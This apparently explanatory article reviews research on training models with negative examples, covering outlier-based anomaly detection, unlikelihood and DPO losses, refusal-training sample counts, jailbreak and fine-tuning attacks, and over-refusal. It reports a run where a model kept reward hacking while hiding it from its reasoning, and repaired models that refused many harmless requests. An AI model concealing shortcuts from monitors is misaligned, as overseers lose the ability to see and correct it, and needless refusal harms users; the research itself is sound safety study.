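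With five known defective samples for each part, the detector had an AUC of 84.4% on unseen types of defect, while the best of the adapted older methods, a version of DRA, reached 67.1%. Little of this lead came from the known defects. A version with only normal samples already scored 83.1%, and adding the store of real defects raised this by less than a tenth of a point. Simulated defects added about as little. With ten known defective samples instead of five, the full system's AUC was slightly lower, at 82.7%, though it located defects on the part more accurately.

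Deleting the stored "defective" features that most resembled normal ones gave the largest single improvement, about 1.2 points. On average, only 1.2% of the points on a defective part belong to the defect, so most of the features the detector stores from such a part describe an intact surface. These features resemble the mislabelled negatives in contrastive learning.

### What decides between help and harm

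A single class can provide good outliers, although Ye and colleagues' shirts badly damaged the detector. In 2022, Liznerski and colleagues trained classifiers on a normal class from CIFAR-10 and outliers from randomly chosen classes of a similar collection. More outlier classes gave better results, but one was enough for good detection. A classifier trained to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting things that aren't cars, even though the test included no beavers.

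Photographs of beavers vary widely, and few look like a car. The network can separate the two classes using broad features of cars, which also separate cars from ships and horses. Shirts differ from tops in only a few details, and those details don't help the network recognize a boot.

A detector needs some known outliers that are close to the normal data if it is to catch other kinds that are close to it. Training on sneakers did nothing for the coverage of pullovers and coats, which stayed below 15%. Outliers close to the normal data cause trouble when the detector has no others. When Ye and colleagues used half shirts and half sneakers, average coverage of the seven unseen kinds rose from 35% to 66%. A mixture with only one sneaker for every nine shirts was still enough to catch every sneaker. Coverage of trousers, which don't closely resemble either shirts or sneakers, fell to 5%.

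The three requests about a former partner's password resemble both one another and permitted requests from people locked out of their own accounts. By analogy with the shirts, training on them alone is risky.

A safety filter also has a harder job than most of these detectors. In an anomaly test, everything unfamiliar is an anomaly, so a detector that flags all of it makes no mistakes. A safety filter can't do the same, because a chatbot receives harmless requests on new subjects every day. Permitted requests are much more varied than a single normal class, such as pictures of airplanes. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed their test, so that all the classes but one were normal, the detectors needed more outliers to do well.

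Good features can matter more than any of these choices. Liznerski and colleagues tried CLIP, a network OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images, as a detector with no further training. They compared each image's similarity to a phrase naming the normal class, such as "a photo of a ship", with its similarity to "a photo of something". If these similarities are 0.25 and 0.22, their formula gives an anomaly score of about 5%.

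With no normal images and no outliers, CLIP reached an AUC of 99.9% on the ImageNet classes and 97.1% on the bird species. A classifier trained from scratch with the full set of outliers reached 84.1% on the birds. CLIP's 400 million training images probably included many of the test classes, so those classes were unseen only in the sense that nobody had labelled them as anomalies. A language model has probably also seen fraud or malware in its training data without anyone labelling it as an anomaly.

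CLIP had an AUC of only 59.0% on handwritten digits. Fine-tuning it on normal digits, with handwritten letters as outliers, raised this to 96.0%, but the same method added only 0.4 points on the birds. The examples made a large difference only where CLIP's existing features were poorly suited to the task.

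## How does a language model learn from examples of what not to write?

A language model has to produce text, while a detector only has to score the items it receives. A bad output shows the model what to avoid, but not which part was bad or what should have replaced it. Training methods deal with these two gaps in different ways.

Ordinary training uses only good examples. The model works through a text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lowering the loss raises p and reduces the total probability of the other tokens, but a plausible bad token may keep most of its probability.

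### Pushing a bad word down

The simplest way to use a bad example is to reverse this process and lower log p for each of its tokens. *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models* (Wick, Silverstein and colleagues, 2020) warns that the reversed objective has no limit, because log p keeps falling as p approaches zero. Cutting a token's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million counts for as much as cutting it from certainty to one in a thousand. Training can therefore keep lowering the probability of tokens that the model would hardly ever write anyway.

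*Unlikelihood training*, which Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced to stop language models from repeating themselves, uses a penalty that fades as the bad token becomes rare:

loss = −log(1 − p)

The unlikelihood loss is 2.30 when the bad token's probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 0.01 when it is 0.01. If a chatbot gives "idiot" a 50% chance of following "You are an", unlikelihood training lowers that probability quickly at first, then hardly at all as it nears zero.

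The two losses differ in how strongly they push down the bad token's *logit*, the score that the model converts into a probability. If the token's probability is p, the reversed loss pushes with a strength of 1 − p, and unlikelihood training with a strength of p. For a token that already has a probability of only 1%, those strengths are 0.99 and 0.01.

Unlikelihood training doesn't specify what the model should write instead. The tokens that gain the most probability are the ones that were already likely, so if "imbecile" was the second most likely word, behind "idiot", the chatbot may just switch to "imbecile".

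### Contrasting it with something better

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, compare each bad token with an alternative drawn from the model's own top predictions:

loss = log(1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺))

Here s⁻ is the logit of the bad token and s⁺ is the logit of the alternative. The exponential equals the bad token's probability divided by the alternative's. If "idiot" has a probability of 50% and the alternative, "expert", has a probability of 5%, the ratio is 10 and the loss is log 11, or about 2.40. Training lowers the loss by making "expert" more likely relative to "idiot".

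Nobody checks the alternative, so it could be another insult. Adolphs and colleagues therefore also train a classifier on the labelled examples, use it to label the model's new outputs as good or bad, and train the model again on those outputs. This can catch a replacement insult if the classifier recognizes it. With this second round, their method gave the best overall results on three tasks: avoiding toxic replies, avoiding contradictions and holding open-ended conversations.

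In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, the training data supply the alternative. Each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one:

loss = −log σ(β[log(p⁺/q⁺) − log(p⁻/q⁻)])

The model being trained gives the preferred answer probability p⁺ and the rejected one p⁻. A frozen copy saved before this training gives them q⁺ and q⁻. The setting β controls how strongly the loss responds to the model's changes from the frozen copy, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a user asks the model to guess a former partner's password, the preferred answer might be a refusal and the rejected one a list of guesses. DPO then makes the refusal more likely relative to the list.

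The loss depends only on how the probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected one, so training can make both less likely. Suppose the preferred refusal and the rejected list of guesses both start at 1%, and training cuts the refusal to 0.5% and the list to 0.005%. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49, even though the refusal is now half as likely. The lost probability has gone to answers that nobody labelled, some of which may be harmful. Refusal training, by contrast, directly raises the probability of a written refusal.

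### Penalizing innocent words

Most words in a malicious sentence are harmless by themselves, but penalizing the sentence usually penalizes them too. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, encountered this problem with chatbots much smaller than today's.

They wrote 500 malicious sentences for training, such as "you are stupid", and 500 similar ones for testing, such as "you are so stupid". For each sentence, a search algorithm looked for an input that would make the sentence a likely reply from the chatbot. A reply counted as likely if its probability exceeded a threshold based on the probabilities the chatbot gave to real replies. When the search succeeded on a training sentence, they used the reversed loss to lower the sentence's probability until it fell below the threshold. They alternated this with ordinary training on real conversations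 so that the chatbot would keep its other abilities.

The table gives the share of malicious sentences for which the search found a working input.

| Source of conversations | Training sentences, before and after | Test sentences, before and after | Test sentences, after training with 2,000 added paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support chats | 16.4%, 0% | 12.6%, 2% | 0% |
| Telephone calls | 27.8%, 3.8% | 27.6%, 13.4% | 2.6% |
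| Film subtitles | 40.7%, 5.8% | 36.6%, 12.2% | 6% |

The model clearly generalized beyond the exact sentences in the training list. But the test sentences were mostly new wordings of the same insults and threats, so these results provide little evidence about new kinds of malice. Another neural network wrote the paraphrases and didn't always preserve the meaning, in one case turning "i will kill you" into a threat of suicide.

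Training also made common words such as "you" and "are" less likely, sometimes in ordinary conversation, because they appeared in so many of the malicious sentences. To prevent this, He and Glass exempted six common words and the end-of-sentence marker from the penalty, so that in "i hate you" it applied only to "hate".

Even so, almost every word in the malicious sentences lost probability. He and Glass would have preferred a narrower effect. In "i shall take my revenge", for example, they thought only the last three words should be penalized. Ordinary conversation changed little, with more than 90% of the chatbot's ten most likely replies staying the same. But the chatbot had not learned which words made a sentence malicious, and He and Glass left open whether this kind of training could teach it to be polite.

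A second experiment penalized dull replies that the chatbots used too often, such as "i don't know". In the chatbot trained on telephone calls, the most common reply fell from 37.4% of all replies to 9.8%. But the chatbots at first wrote long, ungrammatical sentences. He and Glass believe this happened because every penalized reply contained the marker that ends a sentence, so training discouraged the chatbots from stopping. Cutting the penalty on that marker to a tenth of its original size helped.

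Like the former partner in the three password requests, the end marker appeared in every bad example but was irrelevant.

### Changing one word at a time

A penalty can be much more precise if the bad example differs from a good one by a single word, as in Winston's near misses. Noji and Takamura (2020), in *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, made such pairs from Wikipedia by switching present-tense verbs between singular and plural. For example, they changed "is" to "are" in "An industrial park with several companies is located". They did the same with pronouns such as "himself" and "themselves".

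The original sentence supplies the right word, so the loss can require a minimum gap between the two:

loss = max(0, δ − log(p⁺/p⁻))

Here p⁺ is the probability of the correct word, p⁻ the probability of the wrong one, and δ the required gap, or *margin*. When δ is 10, training with this loss raises the probability of "is" relative to "are" until "is" is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely.

Noji and Takamura trained small networks from scratch and tested whether the networks gave the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The sentences were difficult because other words separated the subject from its verb.

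| What comes between the subject and the verb | No negative examples | Unlikelihood | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prepositional phrase | 92.6% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| A clause such as "that like the chef" | 91.5% | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| A clause such as "that the chef likes" | 84.5% | 88.7% | 93.7% |
| A long verb phrase | 82.2% | 90.0% | 99.0% |

The networks trained with the margin loss predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

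Noji and Takamura checked whether the networks had learned a rule or just a list of verbs by removing the negative examples for all 13 verbs in the test. In separate runs, they kept those verbs but removed every negative example of one type of sentence, then tested the network on that type. In most cases, the networks kept most of the benefit of training on negative examples.

Sentences with long verb phrases had one of the larger drops in accuracy, from 99.0% to 90.8% without the test verbs and to 90.1% without that type of sentence. Most of the drop came from a single verb. When the network had to choose between "like" and "likes" and the right answer was "like", accuracy fell from 94% to about 50%, compared with 13% without any negative examples. In sentences that contained neither form, accuracy was still 99.2% without the test verbs and 98.0% without that type of sentence, compared with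 93.5% for networks that had no negative examples.

"Like" is usually a preposition in Wikipedia, so the networks had few ordinary examples of it as a verb. What they learned from other verbs apparently transferred best to words whose grammar they had already learned fairly well. Clauses such as "that the chef likes" were also harder to learn without their own negative examples, and adding hundreds of thousands of sentences with such clauses did not fully make up for the lack of negative examples.

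Subject-verb agreement is a much more clearly defined category than harmful content, and Noji and Takamura drew a huge number of negative examples from a training set of 80 million tokens. Their experiment is therefore evidence that a model can transfer what it learns to withheld cases, but not that it can do so from a handful of examples.

Bad examples can also come from a deliberately flawed model. Wick and colleagues generated sentences with a program that chose each word based only on the previous two. Any three words in a row sounded right, but the whole sentence often made no sense. Penalizing these sentences with the unlikelihood formula made a language model rely less on short word sequences and reduced its errors on the hardest subject-verb agreement cases by up to 46%. The good and bad sentences shared their short-range patterns, so the model had to use longer-range structure to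 tell them apart.

### A second model for wrong answers

A separate part of the system can also learn to recognize bad outputs. DIRECTOR, one of the methods Adolphs and colleagues used for comparison, gives a language model a second output layer, or *head*. This head estimates whether each possible next token is desirable, and the system combines that estimate with the usual probabilities. The system can then give "idiot" a low probability even where it is a likely next word in internet English.

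Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated the two roles completely. They fine-tuned one version of a pretrained model on questions with correct answers and another version on questions with wrong answers. They then scored each possible answer by the ratio of its likelihoods under the two versions:

score = log p⁺ − log p⁻

Here p⁺ comes from the version trained on correct answers and p⁻ from the version trained on wrong ones. One of the questions asks which substance is a compound. The right answer is table salt, but salt water is tempting. Suppose the first version gives salt water a probability of 10% and table salt 8%, so it would choose salt water on its own. If the second version gives them 20% and 2%, the ratio p⁺/p⁻ is 0.5 for salt water and 4 for table salt, so table salt is chosen.

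This design let Hamdan and Yuret change only the number of wrong answers, which is hard to do with DPO. Their main test was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with 6,615 for training and 1,172 for testing. They also used HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the best ending for a short description. The table gives the accuracy after training on the full sets.

| Model | Test | Before fine-tuning | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
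|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 84.6% | 83.6% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Most of the improvement came suddenly. Training Mistral-7B on 128 wrong answers instead of 64 added nearly 15 percentage points on ARC, with only eight more training steps. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Using the original pretrained model instead of the version trained on correct answers gave a similar learning curve, so the correct answers were barely needed.

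Hamdan and Yuret also compared three sources of wrong answers for ARC. For the question about compounds, a plausible wrong answer was "salt water", which came from the question's own options. An irrelevant one was "reduce the energy requirements", from a different ARC question, and an unrelated one was "is playing the piano", from HellaSwag. Plausible answers helped most, followed by irrelevant ones. Even unrelated answers raised accuracy to about 70%, compared with 66% from correct answers alone.

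The likelihoods help explain why. Training the model on correct answers made those answers more likely but hardly reduced the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. Training on wrong answers made plausible wrong answers much more likely and correct ones less likely, even on test questions, although this version had never been fine-tuned on a correct answer. The ratio of the two versions' likelihoods therefore separated right answers from wrong ones much more sharply.

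Hamdan and Yuret argue that wrong answers to a few hundred questions can't contain the facts needed for the test, so the pretrained model must already have had most of that knowledge, and the negative examples just made it easier to use. If they are right, the examples pointed to a category of false answers that the model could already represent, rather than building a new one. That would explain why so few examples were enough.

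The jump might also have come partly from the second version learning to recognize the style of the wrong options. Wrong options in an exam can have telltale features besides being wrong, and a language model wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag. The search networks learned to recognize this kind of style when Zhang, Li and colleagues trained them on machine-written negatives. Unrelated answers can't teach the style of ARC's wrong options, so this explanation doesn't account for the rise to 70%, but it could account for some of the further 11 points. Training on the wrong answers from one exam and testing on a different exam would help settle this.

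The method is also hard to use for generating text, so all the tests were multiple choice. Choosing the best of four answers is easier than never producing a bad one. This limitation matters less for a guard model, which only scores existing text. Hamdan and Yuret suggest using their method to check answers for accuracy.

### Punishing the confession

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that get high scores. This can encourage *reward hacking*, in which the model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Penalizing shortcuts should discourage this, but only if the penalty is applied to actual shortcuts.

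Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning, which it produces before its answer. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

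If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

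The penalized examples fit both "taking a shortcut" and "writing about a shortcut", so the model could stop writing about shortcuts while still taking them. Separating the two categories would require examples that fit only one of them. Reasoning that considers a shortcut and rejects it should receive no penalty, and a shortcut taken without being mentioned should receive one. The second kind of example is hard to collect because somebody has to detect the shortcut from the solution alone. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

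## How few refusal examples does a language model need?

Unlike a penalty, refusal training shows the model what to answer instead. Researchers have reported success with anywhere from one pair of request and refusal to many thousands. Most of that range comes from differences in what each model could already do, and some from how the researchers trained and tested it.

### Installing refusal

In 2023 many open chatbots were pretrained models that developers had fine-tuned only on helpful answers. One, built from Meta's LLaMA 7B, gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals, to its 20,000 ordinary training examples. The chatbot's answers became less harmful with just 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large improvement.

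Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) later repeated the experiment in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, using Llama 2 7B and the same sources of data, and added more points to the curve. The table gives the attack success rate for harmful requests that people had altered to get past a model's defences.

| Safety examples added to 20,000 ordinary ones | Random examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|
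| 0 | about 58% | – |
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Fifty random examples did little, and most of the improvement came between 50 and 250. Going from 500 to 1,000 brought a further improvement of less than two percentage points.

Two studies from 2026 show that the number of refusal examples alone is a poor guide to how reliably a model will refuse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned pretrained models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. The Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B models trained on refusals that included an explanation complied with at most 2% of plainly worded harmful requests. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, fine-tuned similar models on 1,000 harmful requests paired with stock refusals, along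 with 9,000 ordinary examples. On one of the same test sets, those models gave harmful answers to 24% to 49% of requests.

So four times as many refusals produced a much worse result. Refusals made up 20% of the training data in the first study and 10% in the second, and the studies also differed in their harmful requests, training settings and judges. The content of the refusals mattered too. When Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues replaced the stock refusals with responses that explained what was wrong with each request, the harmful share fell to between 11% and 35%.

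Further training also weakens refusals installed this way. After training on 10,000 ordinary examples, the models trained on stock refusals gave harmful answers to 75% to 87% of the harmful requests, compared with 59% to 70% for the models trained on explanations. A number of refusal examples that is enough at first may therefore be too few if the model is fine-tuned again.

### Choosing the examples

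The selected examples in the table came from a pool of 2,483. Pham and colleagues sorted the pool into four types by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. Fifty refusals of harmful requests worked better than fifty examples of any other type. The researchers then had a language model label each example with a category of harm, and drew equally from each category so that rare ones weren't left out.

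Interpolating between the rows of the table suggests that 150 selected examples did about as well as 200 random ones. That is about a quarter fewer examples, which is useful if each one costs money to write. With 1,000 examples, selection made almost no difference.

*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* describes a far larger reduction in training examples. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity at each token whether the model would refuse. The classifier's output is the *refusal score*. In several models with poor safety records, the score stayed high through most of the reasoning about a harmful request, then fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer.

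Yin and colleagues used the size of this collapse to choose training examples:

misalignment score = highest refusal score during the reasoning − refusal score just before the answer

A request with refusal scores of 0.9 and 0.2 gets a misalignment score of 0.7. The researchers computed this score for 40,000 safety examples and trained two models on only the 700 with the highest scores.

| Attack success rate | Before training | 700 selected examples | All 40,000 |
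|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, Llama-based model | 32.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| JailbreakBench, Qwen-based model | 31.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| WildJailbreak, Llama-based model | 19.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| WildJailbreak, Qwen-based model | 38.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |

Training on the 700 examples achieved most of the improvement, but it left two to six times as many successful attacks as training on the full set. The comparison also doesn't include 700 random examples, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from careful selection. Random examples might have done nearly as well, because these models had little left to learn. Yin and colleagues identified the *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token to another, that lowered the models' refusal score. When they switched off these heads, a small share of the total, attack success fell below 10% without any refusal training.

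### Recovering refusal with ten examples

Training a chatbot to reason can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The chatbot Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responds safely to 83% of the harmful requests in three test sets, but s1.1-7B, a reasoning model trained from it, responds safely to only 38%. To try to restore the model's refusals, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained three copies of s1.1-7B, each on ten examples from a different safety dataset. The resulting models responded safely to 88%, 89% and 98% of the requests. Training on about 1,000 examples from each dataset instead of ten gave 98% to 99.5%.

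A good reason to prefer the smaller number is that training on the larger sets cut the model's average accuracy on reasoning tests from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%.

But the ten-example models also refused 48% to 70% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, whereas s1.1-7B had refused none of them. The ten examples taught refusal much better than they taught the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

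A thousand examples can also have no effect. When Xie and colleagues trained only a small add-on to the model, the original examples from one dataset did not change any of the three safety scores. After the model had rephrased those examples in its own words, the same training raised the average score to 98.7%.

### Recovering refusal with one example

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and this can weaken its refusals even if the data are harmless. Training Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 18.5%. Customers with bad intentions can weaken a model's refusals much more by training it on 100 harmful questions and answers.

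In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used a single refusal to repair models damaged in these ways. The training example paired a request for ways to bypass system security checks with a short apology and advice to follow security guidelines. They trained each model on this pair ten times, which took a minute or two of computing time.

| Model | Original attack success | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
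|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair worked about equally well after 1,000 harmful examples. It also worked when the harmful data included the same question about security checks, paired with a harmful answer. The models also kept what they had learned from harmless customer data. For example, Llama's accuracy on maths word problems stayed at 84.9%.

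GPT-4.1 went from 96.4% to 0% after fine-tuning on ten refusals. Ten is the minimum number of examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, so the number has no scientific meaning.

All three models in the table ended up with lower attack success rates than they had originally, so the refusal examples did more than undo the damage. They may have made the models more likely to refuse in general. The tests of the models' other abilities covered database queries, maths, summaries, general knowledge and open-ended chat. Few of those tasks look harmful, so the tests would have detected little over-refusal.

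### How the one example was found

Zhang, He and colleagues began with 256 harmful requests from 11 categories and had Llama 2 7B write the refusals. An optimization with two levels then searched for the best pair. The inner level trains the damaged model on a candidate, and the outer level scores the repaired model:

score = D(original, repaired) on harmful requests + D(damaged, repaired) on the customer's task

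D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' output probabilities differ. A low score means that the repaired model treats harmful requests as the original did and still does the customer's task as the damaged model did. (The full formula has one more term, which keeps the search stable.)

The search therefore uses the undamaged model, a set of harmful requests and 256 written refusals. As in *Rapid Response*, the count of "one example" leaves out most of the material used to produce the result.

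However, the search may hardly have been necessary. On a damaged Llama 2 with an attack success rate of 95.2%, single refusals about specific harms lowered the rate to between 0.6% and 16.4%. Three vaguer ones, including a refusal to explain how to "cause damage", lowered it to 0.3% or less. When Zhang, He and colleagues ran the search on a different dataset, it picked the request "Tell me something bad" with a reply that the assistant didn't understand the question. The request is barely harmful and the reply is barely a refusal, yet the pair brought both Llama models back to an attack success rate of 0%.

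### The low-rank explanation

For each example, training computes a *gradient*, which specifies how to change every weight to make the desired answer more likely. The gradient for one of the model's weight matrices is itself a matrix. A standard technique, *singular value decomposition*, splits it into separate directions of change, each with a strength σ. The share of the gradient in the k strongest of its r directions is

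share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

If a gradient has four directions with strengths of 10, 5, 1 and 1, the two strongest account for 125/127, or about 98%, of its total squared strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose matrices have thousands of possible directions, the 20 strongest accounted for 92% of the gradient from a refusal. A gradient concentrated in so few directions is called *low-rank*.

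Zhang, He and colleagues also compared the directions of weight change from one general refusal with those from the average over all 256. The overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the model and the example, where 1 means complete overlap. The main directions were also nearly opposite to those of the harmful training. These results suggest that one refusal changes the model in almost the same way as 256 would, and that this change reverses the effect of the harmful training. Changing the weights along only the 20 strongest directions restored refusals, but changing them too far made the model refuse harmless requests.

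The low rank is not very surprising, because any short text produces a low-rank gradient, whatever its subject. One example's gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one terms, one for each token. The overlap is better evidence, but some of it may come from shared wording, since refusals tend to use the same few phrases. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues compared gradients at a model's output layer by cosine similarity. The gradient for a stock refusal had a cosine of 0.30 with the gradient for an arbitrary fixed sentence, and −0.05 with the gradient for refusals written to suit each request. At that layer, at least, the gradient's direction depended more on whether the answer was fixed than on whether it was a refusal.

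Zhang, He and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the number of training steps depends on how many directions matter, not on the size of the model. This fits their finding that versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all converged within ten passes. But the proof only covers how quickly a model fits the refusal it is shown, not whether it then refuses other requests.

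### Pointing to a category

One refusal about security checks is consistent with many rules, including "refuse everything", and the repair included no examples of permitted requests to narrow them down. Yet the repaired models refused many kinds of harmful request and still solved maths problems.

The boundary must therefore have come from the models' earlier training, much of which evidently survived the 100 harmful examples. One-shot recovery measures how many examples it takes to point a model to a category it already has, rather than to teach it one.

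Refusal training may also work partly by using a category the model already has. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues trained a pretrained Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests with a fixed, unrelated sentence. The model learned this in about 100 training steps, as fast as it learned a fixed refusal, and it gave the same sentence in reply to harmful requests it had never seen. So it could already group harmful requests together, and almost any response could be attached to the group.

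Similarly, the chatbot without safety training in Bianchi and colleagues' study usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it often complied when told to write an argument for that claim.

Installing refusal takes hundreds of examples and recovering it takes one, and earlier refusal training is clearly part of the reason. Pham and colleagues gave the same kind of training to the pretrained Llama 3 and to the version Meta had already trained to refuse, then scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 4. With 100 random safety examples, the pretrained model scored 1.80 and the previously trained model scored 0.83. Even with 50 examples, the previously trained model scored 1.28. Some of this advantage must come from old refusals that survived the new training, rather than from faster learning.

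The two counts are also hard to compare because the safety examples were diluted. Fifty safety examples among 20,000 ordinary ones are 0.25% of the training data, while the single refusal in the recovery experiment was all of it. A pretrained model trained only on one refusal, repeated ten times, might also start refusing requests, perhaps including harmless ones such as requests for recipes. The cleanest test would apply the one-shot procedure to a pretrained model and measure its refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

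### When the wording changes

Refusals learned from one phrasing can fail on another, even when the change is very mild and the harm is the same. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others to refuse harmful instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into one. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than the models trained on instructions did. Training on half questions and half instructions worked much better than training on questions alone.

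Newer models have the same weakness. In Kim and Kim's study, the Llama and Mistral models that complied with at most 2% of plain requests complied with an average of 21% and 16%, respectively, on four jailbreak-style test sets. Versions trained on refusals without explanations did worse, at 25% and 27%. Much more refusal training doesn't remove the gap. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded safely to 97% of JailbreakBench requests but only 57% of WildJailbreak requests, many of which are disguised.

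Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, tried to cover more wordings with the same number of examples. They collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded the activity each one produced in a middle layer of Mistral 7B. Prompts that looked very different to a reader often produced similar activity, which suggests that a few examples could represent many. To choose the examples, they repeatedly added the prompt farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen.

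Choosing prompts this way helped only slightly. After training on 100 chosen prompts, the model explicitly refused 498 of 2,000 requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 461 after training on 100 random prompts. On a second set of 2,000 requests, which combined known jailbreak techniques, it refused 940 compared with 905. The number of examples mattered far more. Going from 50 chosen prompts to 60 raised refusals on WildJailbreak from 141 to 388. Even with 100, the model explicitly refused fewer than half the requests in each set, though some of its other answers may have been harmless.

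A model can also do well on newly worded harmful requests by refusing too much. The reasoning models that Xie and colleagues repaired with ten examples responded safely to between 86% and 98% of the requests in WildJailbreak, far more than the original chatbot did. But they also refused about half or more of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, so their high scores are weak evidence that they recognized disguised harm. Testing them on harmless requests disguised in the same way would give better evidence.

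## Does avoidance learned on one kind of harm extend to others?

A single refusal about bypassing security checks made damaged chatbots refuse many other kinds of harmful request again. The models may have one internal category, something like "harmful", which the example pointed to. Or earlier training may have taught them to refuse fraud, malware and hate speech separately, and the example revived a general habit of refusing. The difference matters to a developer who has examples of only some kinds of harm, because learning to refuse break-in requests should help a model refuse requests for hate speech if it has one category, but each kind of harm needs its own examples if it has many.

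To see whether avoidance extends to other harms, researchers train a model to avoid one kind of harm, or disable whatever in the model produces it, and then test the model on another kind. Before starting, they have to remove examples that belong to both kinds, such as a program that steals personal data, which is both malware and a privacy violation. They also need to test the model on harmless requests, because a model that no longer works at all would also stop producing the second kind of harm.

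### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, looked for the weights that chatbots need to produce harmful answers. They collected 412 harmful requests and had a jailbroken copy of each chatbot answer them. They then gave every weight a score:

score = weight × gradient of the loss with respect to that weight

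The loss here is −log p, where p is the probability of the harmful answer. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus its score. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, so setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. The weights with the most negative scores therefore contribute most to harmful answers.

The researchers also scored the weights on harmless instructions and left unchanged any that mattered much for those. They set the rest of the top-scoring weights to zero, about 0.0005% of the model, or roughly 40,000 of the 8 billion weights in Llama 3.1 8B.

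A refusal doesn't show whether a chatbot could have answered, so the tests used jailbreaks. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to how willing and specific it was. Removing the weights cut Llama's average score from 0.281 to 0.002 under one jailbreak, which adds an optimized string of characters to the request. The score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35 under the strongest attack, which disables the weights behind refusal and supplies the first words of a harmful answer. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had essentially no effect.

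Orgad and colleagues tested across kinds of harm using malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violations and adult content. They found the weights from requests of one kind and tested the chatbot on another, with the overlap removed. Harmful output fell substantially for every pair of kinds in all three chatbots tested. Weights found from malware requests, for example, also mattered for hate speech and for instructions on hurting people.

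The weights found from different kinds of harm overlapped with each other, but hardly at all with the weights behind trivia answers. As a check on the method, the researchers also removed the trivia weights. Harmful output fell at about the same rate as trivia accuracy, so the method can't remove every ability cleanly.

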